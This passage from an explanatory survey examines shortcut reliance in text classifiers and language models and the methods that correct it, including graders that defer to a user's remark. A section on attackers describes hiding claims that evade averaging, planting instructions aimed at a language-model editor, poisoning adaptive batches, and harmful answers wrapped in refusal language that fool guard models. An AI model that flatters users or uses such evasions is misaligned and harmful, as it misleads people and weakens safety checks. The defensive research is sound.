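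On film reviews, the system found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns of words such as "terrible" and "excellent" that it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, since such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. The test's design may also explain the result. The edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, so the editor must replace "terrible" with another negative expression, and the classifier can respond to that instead.

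In an audit of 100 edits that the system had accepted, 94 preserved the correct label. But when several verified patterns occur in one text, the editor removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each contributes. The second stage also needs labelled data, which the customer of a commercial classifier may not have.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their system can't find shortcuts that nobody can write as a line of code, such as topic or style. Such shortcuts are not unusual. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), a benchmark for text classifiers, has separate categories for shortcuts based on the occurrence of particular words, on style, and on concepts.

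Tests can also start from the classifier instead of the data. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) estimates how much each word influenced a prediction, then has a language model weaken the most influential word or insert a distracting one. If the prediction changes but the meaning hasn't, the test has found a failure. This method produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as rewriting by simple rules, and showed that the classifiers relied too much on names and formatting. But some of the accepted rewrites are doubtful. One example in the paper changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a sentiment classifier could reasonably change its prediction in response.

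### A shortcut that few people would have listed

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can associate a topic with a sequence of parts of speech. Asked "Where is Paris located?", a model correctly answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

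To study this in a controlled setting, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or an artist's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 when a test prompt used the pattern it had learned for that kind of fact, and 0.40 when the prompt used another kind's pattern. With the familiar pattern, it still scored 0.93 after key words were replaced with their opposites. This shows that models can learn the shortcut, but not how often they do, because the researchers built the correlation into the training data.

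Shaib and colleagues' evidence about finished models is weaker. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted into the prompts, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar templates and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But they classed a template as familiar if the model had answered its original wording correctly. Even a model without this shortcut would tend to do better on templates where it had already succeeded, so part of the gap comes from the selection. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they can't confirm that the model trained on those templates. They also tested no reasoning models.

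Even someone who knew about this shortcut would find it hard to correct by averaging, because grammatical patterns can't be reduced to a short list like the three values of the user's remark. The obvious substitute is to reword the prompt, and the controlled experiment gives a rough idea of the effect. With the 7-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing raised the score from 0.51 to 0.63 on prompts with a misleading pattern and lowered it from 0.92 to 0.75 on prompts with the familiar one. Rewording therefore seems to weaken the shortcut without removing it.

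### Correcting one shortcut can expose another

Suppose the simplified grader also favours long solutions, adding 2.00 to the log-odds for a long one and subtracting 2.00 for a short one. An incorrect solution is long, has unconvincing working and carries a disapproving remark. Its log-odds are −1.39 − 2.94 + 2.00 = −2.33, a 9% chance of being correct, so the grader rightly fails it. With an approving remark, the same solution would score 97%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 53%, so the solution passes, because the disapproving remark no longer offsets the grader's unchanged reliance on length.

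Retraining a model to ignore one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another. If a remark in a grader's training data predicts the correct grade 95% of the time, also using length barely lowers the training loss. Once the data are balanced so that the remark no longer predicts the grade, using length can lower the loss by more, and the model may learn to give length more weight. Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after a 2023 study of image classifiers.

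Ravuru and Srivastava offer newer evidence of a related problem, that a correction can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. They retrained BERT on CivilComments alongside a small model given only the shortcut features, so that BERT would learn what those features can't explain. Worst-group accuracy was 65.96% with the features UNMASK had found and 69.34% with a simple list of the words most associated with the labels. Among comments about each of the eight demographic groups, the UNMASK version wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic ones but missed more toxic ones.

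*InjecGuard* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. A standard shortcut correction reduced false alarms but also lowered performance on malicious inputs by 10.42%, a drop that a company tracking only false alarms would have missed.

A model's resistance to one shortcut also poorly predicts its resistance to others. Without correction, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, a test for reliance on word overlap, while BERT scored 52.4%. But on CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, three points below BERT's. Corrections also work better against some shortcuts than others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026), a modified training objective helped substantially against shortcuts based on capital letters and word overlap,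 but hardly at all against one based on a speaker's name placed before the text.

A system can in principle correct for several known shortcuts at test time, but the number of versions of each submission multiplies with every shortcut added. Combining three remarks, two lengths and two genders makes 12 versions, and averaging over ten patterns that are each present or absent would take 1,024.

### Rewriting the input to resemble the training data

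Some recent methods don't require the user to name a shortcut. *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation* (Song, Ojo and Curry, 2026) starts from the observation that a classifier often fails on texts in a style it was not trained on. BERT trained on Amazon reviews classified sentiment with 90.4% accuracy on other Amazon reviews, 68.5% on film reviews and 45.0% on SemEval, another sentiment test. Some of that drop may come from harder texts rather than their style.

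Song and colleagues' method gives a language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters a few examples from the training data and asks it to rewrite the new text several times in the style of those examples. The unchanged classifier labels the rewrites, and the method combines its predictions. An earlier version told the model to change details where necessary, which could reverse the text's meaning. Song and colleagues instead tell the model what to preserve. For toxic comments, it must keep every insult word for word. They report that this makes classifiers more robust than unrestricted rewriting does.

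This method rewrites the text in the style in which the classifier works best, whereas counterfactual averaging enforces invariance by trying every value of the misleading feature. Rewriting helps if the original style is unfamiliar to the classifier, but it does not remove shortcuts that operate within the training style. For example, a maths submission rewritten to look like the training data would still contain the user's remark.

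The editor may also do some of the classifying. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, it rewrites a sarcastic line about a film as a product review and adds "Don't waste your money." The original contains no such advice, so the editor must have detected the negative sentiment and made it explicit. Prompting the editor for the label directly would show how much the separate classifier contributes.

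### What each method needs, and how many calls it makes

The table compares the main methods. Its last column shows the number of model calls, including the one that classifies the text, for a single input whose misleading attribute has three possible values.

| Method | Weights or internal activations | Probability of the whole text | Batch of inputs | Editor | Calls or other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
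| Tent | Yes | No | Yes | No | Gradient step per batch |
| TPT (images) | Gradients for the prompt | No | No | No, only random crops | 64 views, one gradient step |
| SEraser (images) | Gradients for the prompt | No | No | No, but a part that should not decide the answer | Gradient steps on that part |
| RoboShot | Activations | No | No | No, but a description of the feature | One call, after a description for each task |
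| Causal trimming | Activations and class weights | No | Only for the running average | Yes | About 128 edited versions |
| System 2 Attention | No | No | No | The model itself | 2 |
| Rewriting in the training style | No | No | No, but examples from training | Yes | Two for each rewrite |
| Out-of-context prompting | No | No | No | The model itself | 10 |
| Averaging, equal weights | No | No | No | Yes | 6 |
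| Averaging, likelihood weights | No | Yes | No | Yes | Up to 9 |
| Select-CTTA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 9 |

Out-of-context prompting takes ten model calls (one for the initial guess and three in each of three rounds), regardless of how many values the attribute has. But each round draws a value at random, so if the attribute has three values, the three rounds cover all of them only 22% of the time.

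Counterfactual averaging makes one edit and one classification for each value, so three values take six calls and five values take ten, as many as three rounds of out-of-context prompting. For three values, likelihood weighting can require up to three more calls to compute the probability of each version. Equal weighting needs only three calls if a fixed rule makes the edits, as it did for the user's remark. The procedure that Matton and colleagues used for gender, in which a second model judged each rewrite, would take nine calls for three values, plus up to three more to correct rejected rewrites.

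Rewriting a text takes more compute than returning a label, because the model has to generate every word. For a biography of 500 tokens, out-of-context prompting generates about 3,000 tokens of rewritten text and counterfactual averaging about 1,500. Out-of-context prompting is also slower because, even when its rounds run in parallel, each answer has to wait for four consecutive calls instead of two. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that methods of this kind avoid the cost of training but may have to repeat their work every time somebody uses the model. Retraining could therefore be cheaper for a company with millions of queries, but not for a teacher with 30 submissions.

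### Open-ended answers and agents

The evidence for both rewriting methods comes from classification and multiple-choice tests, so it is unclear how well they would work in a chat assistant. Essays can't be averaged the way probabilities can, so for open-ended tasks Cotta and Maddison suggest asking the model to choose among the answers to the rewritten inputs. A shortcut could return at this step. If the model is given the original request when it chooses, it may pick the essay that agrees with the user.

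Correction is harder for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose a user's mistaken opinion leads an agent to delete the wrong file. Running the task once for each version of the opinion would reveal the problem, but only in a simulation, because the agent can't both delete and keep a real file. Applying the correction at every step avoids this, but with out-of-context prompting a 20-step task would take 200 calls instead of 20. The text to edit would also include the results of earlier actions, so an opinion that had influenced the first step could persist in the later text even after the editor removed it from the user's message.

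### Whether this protects against an attacker

Making a model invariant to one feature does not limit the effect of others. Suppose a grader averages its verdicts over three versions of a submission, each with a different closing remark. A student who wants to mislead it can put a claim in the middle of the proof instead, or attribute the claim to a professor. The claim then appears in all three versions, so averaging does not remove its effect. An attacker needs only one influential feature that the defender has missed, and evidence from UNMASK suggests that a classifier can have many.

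Shortcuts of this kind affect safety systems as well as graders. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models, which check other models' answers for harmful content, can mistake a harmful answer for a safe one when the answer contains refusal language. Shaib and colleagues found that the grammatical form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. A defender could add either feature to the list only after it became public.

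An attacker can also target the editor if it is a language model, because it reads whatever the attacker wrote, including any instructions addressed to it. A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness, but it can only change features in predictable places.

Methods that adapt to incoming inputs add another risk, because one user's inputs can affect predictions for others. The grader described earlier estimates how reliable approving remarks are at a school from the share of approved solutions with convincing working. If 95% of 100 approved solutions are correct, about 77 have convincing working. Suppose someone then submits another 100 approved solutions, all with unconvincing working. The share with convincing working falls to 38.5%, and the estimated share that are correct falls from 95% to 31%. The grader will now fail honest students with right answers but unconvincing working, whom it would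 have passed before.

The possible damage depends on what the batch controls. Tent changes the model's weights, so bad inputs can have a lasting effect. Song and colleagues list unstable updates and interference between successive inputs among the risks of such adaptation. Select-CTTA uses its batch only to choose between two weightings, so an attacker could at most make it choose the worse one. TPT and SEraser tune a separate prompt for each image, so one user's image can't affect the next user's prediction.

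When the defender can't name the spurious feature, it may help to add random noise to copies of the input and take a majority vote over the model's predictions on them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes this as a proposed defense against *backdoors*, which are shortcuts planted in a model on purpose. It works only if the noise disrupts the planted cue more than the content relevant to the label. It would therefore do little against an approving remark, which would survive a few random changes of wording about as well as the working would.

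### What a developer who can retrain may do instead

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to every training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. A developer can do this without balancing the training data or otherwise editing the examples. For the grader, the instruction might be to assume that the user's remark is always right. The idea is that when the instruction already produces the behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a habit.

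They tested this on two shortcuts that Africa and Mani later studied in their work on consistency training. For restaurant reviews, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative, then tested it on reviews with the opposite association. The best instruction, which told the model to rate reviews with ambiance higher, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. For sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B on problems about common divisors in which the user was always right. Most instructions to treat the user as correct made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later, but slightly reduced its accuracy on the task itself.

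Inoculation prompting needs no editor and no extra calls after training, but someone must still name the shortcut. Specific instructions about which reviews to rate higher worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. Changing only the first word of "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond" made the method far less effective against sycophancy.

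A developer can partly predict which wording will work by trying each instruction on the model before training. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour generally prevented more of it later, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour, so the instructions could not be compared in this way.

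Applying the method to data without the fault did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, though in one setting the model became worse at following instructions in general. A developer who is unsure whether the data contain a shortcut can therefore try the method at modest risk. But it is designed to stop a model from learning a fault during new training, and these experiments don't show that it would remove a fault the model already has, such as the grader's deference to users.

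Retraining only the last layer of a classifier can correct an existing fault and takes little compute. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with groups of equal size, defined by their verified patterns. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The same approach did not help on MNLI, where it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

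Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose a training method meant to work without a named shortcut. It compares the gradient from each training example with the gradient from a small validation set in which the shortcut doesn't work. It gives less weight to examples whose gradients point in a different direction, or mainly affect the final answer and not the reasoning before it. They tested it on a model with only 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10 when the size of the first number usually gives the answer away. The validation set was easy to build because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut would have to find labelled data in which it fails.
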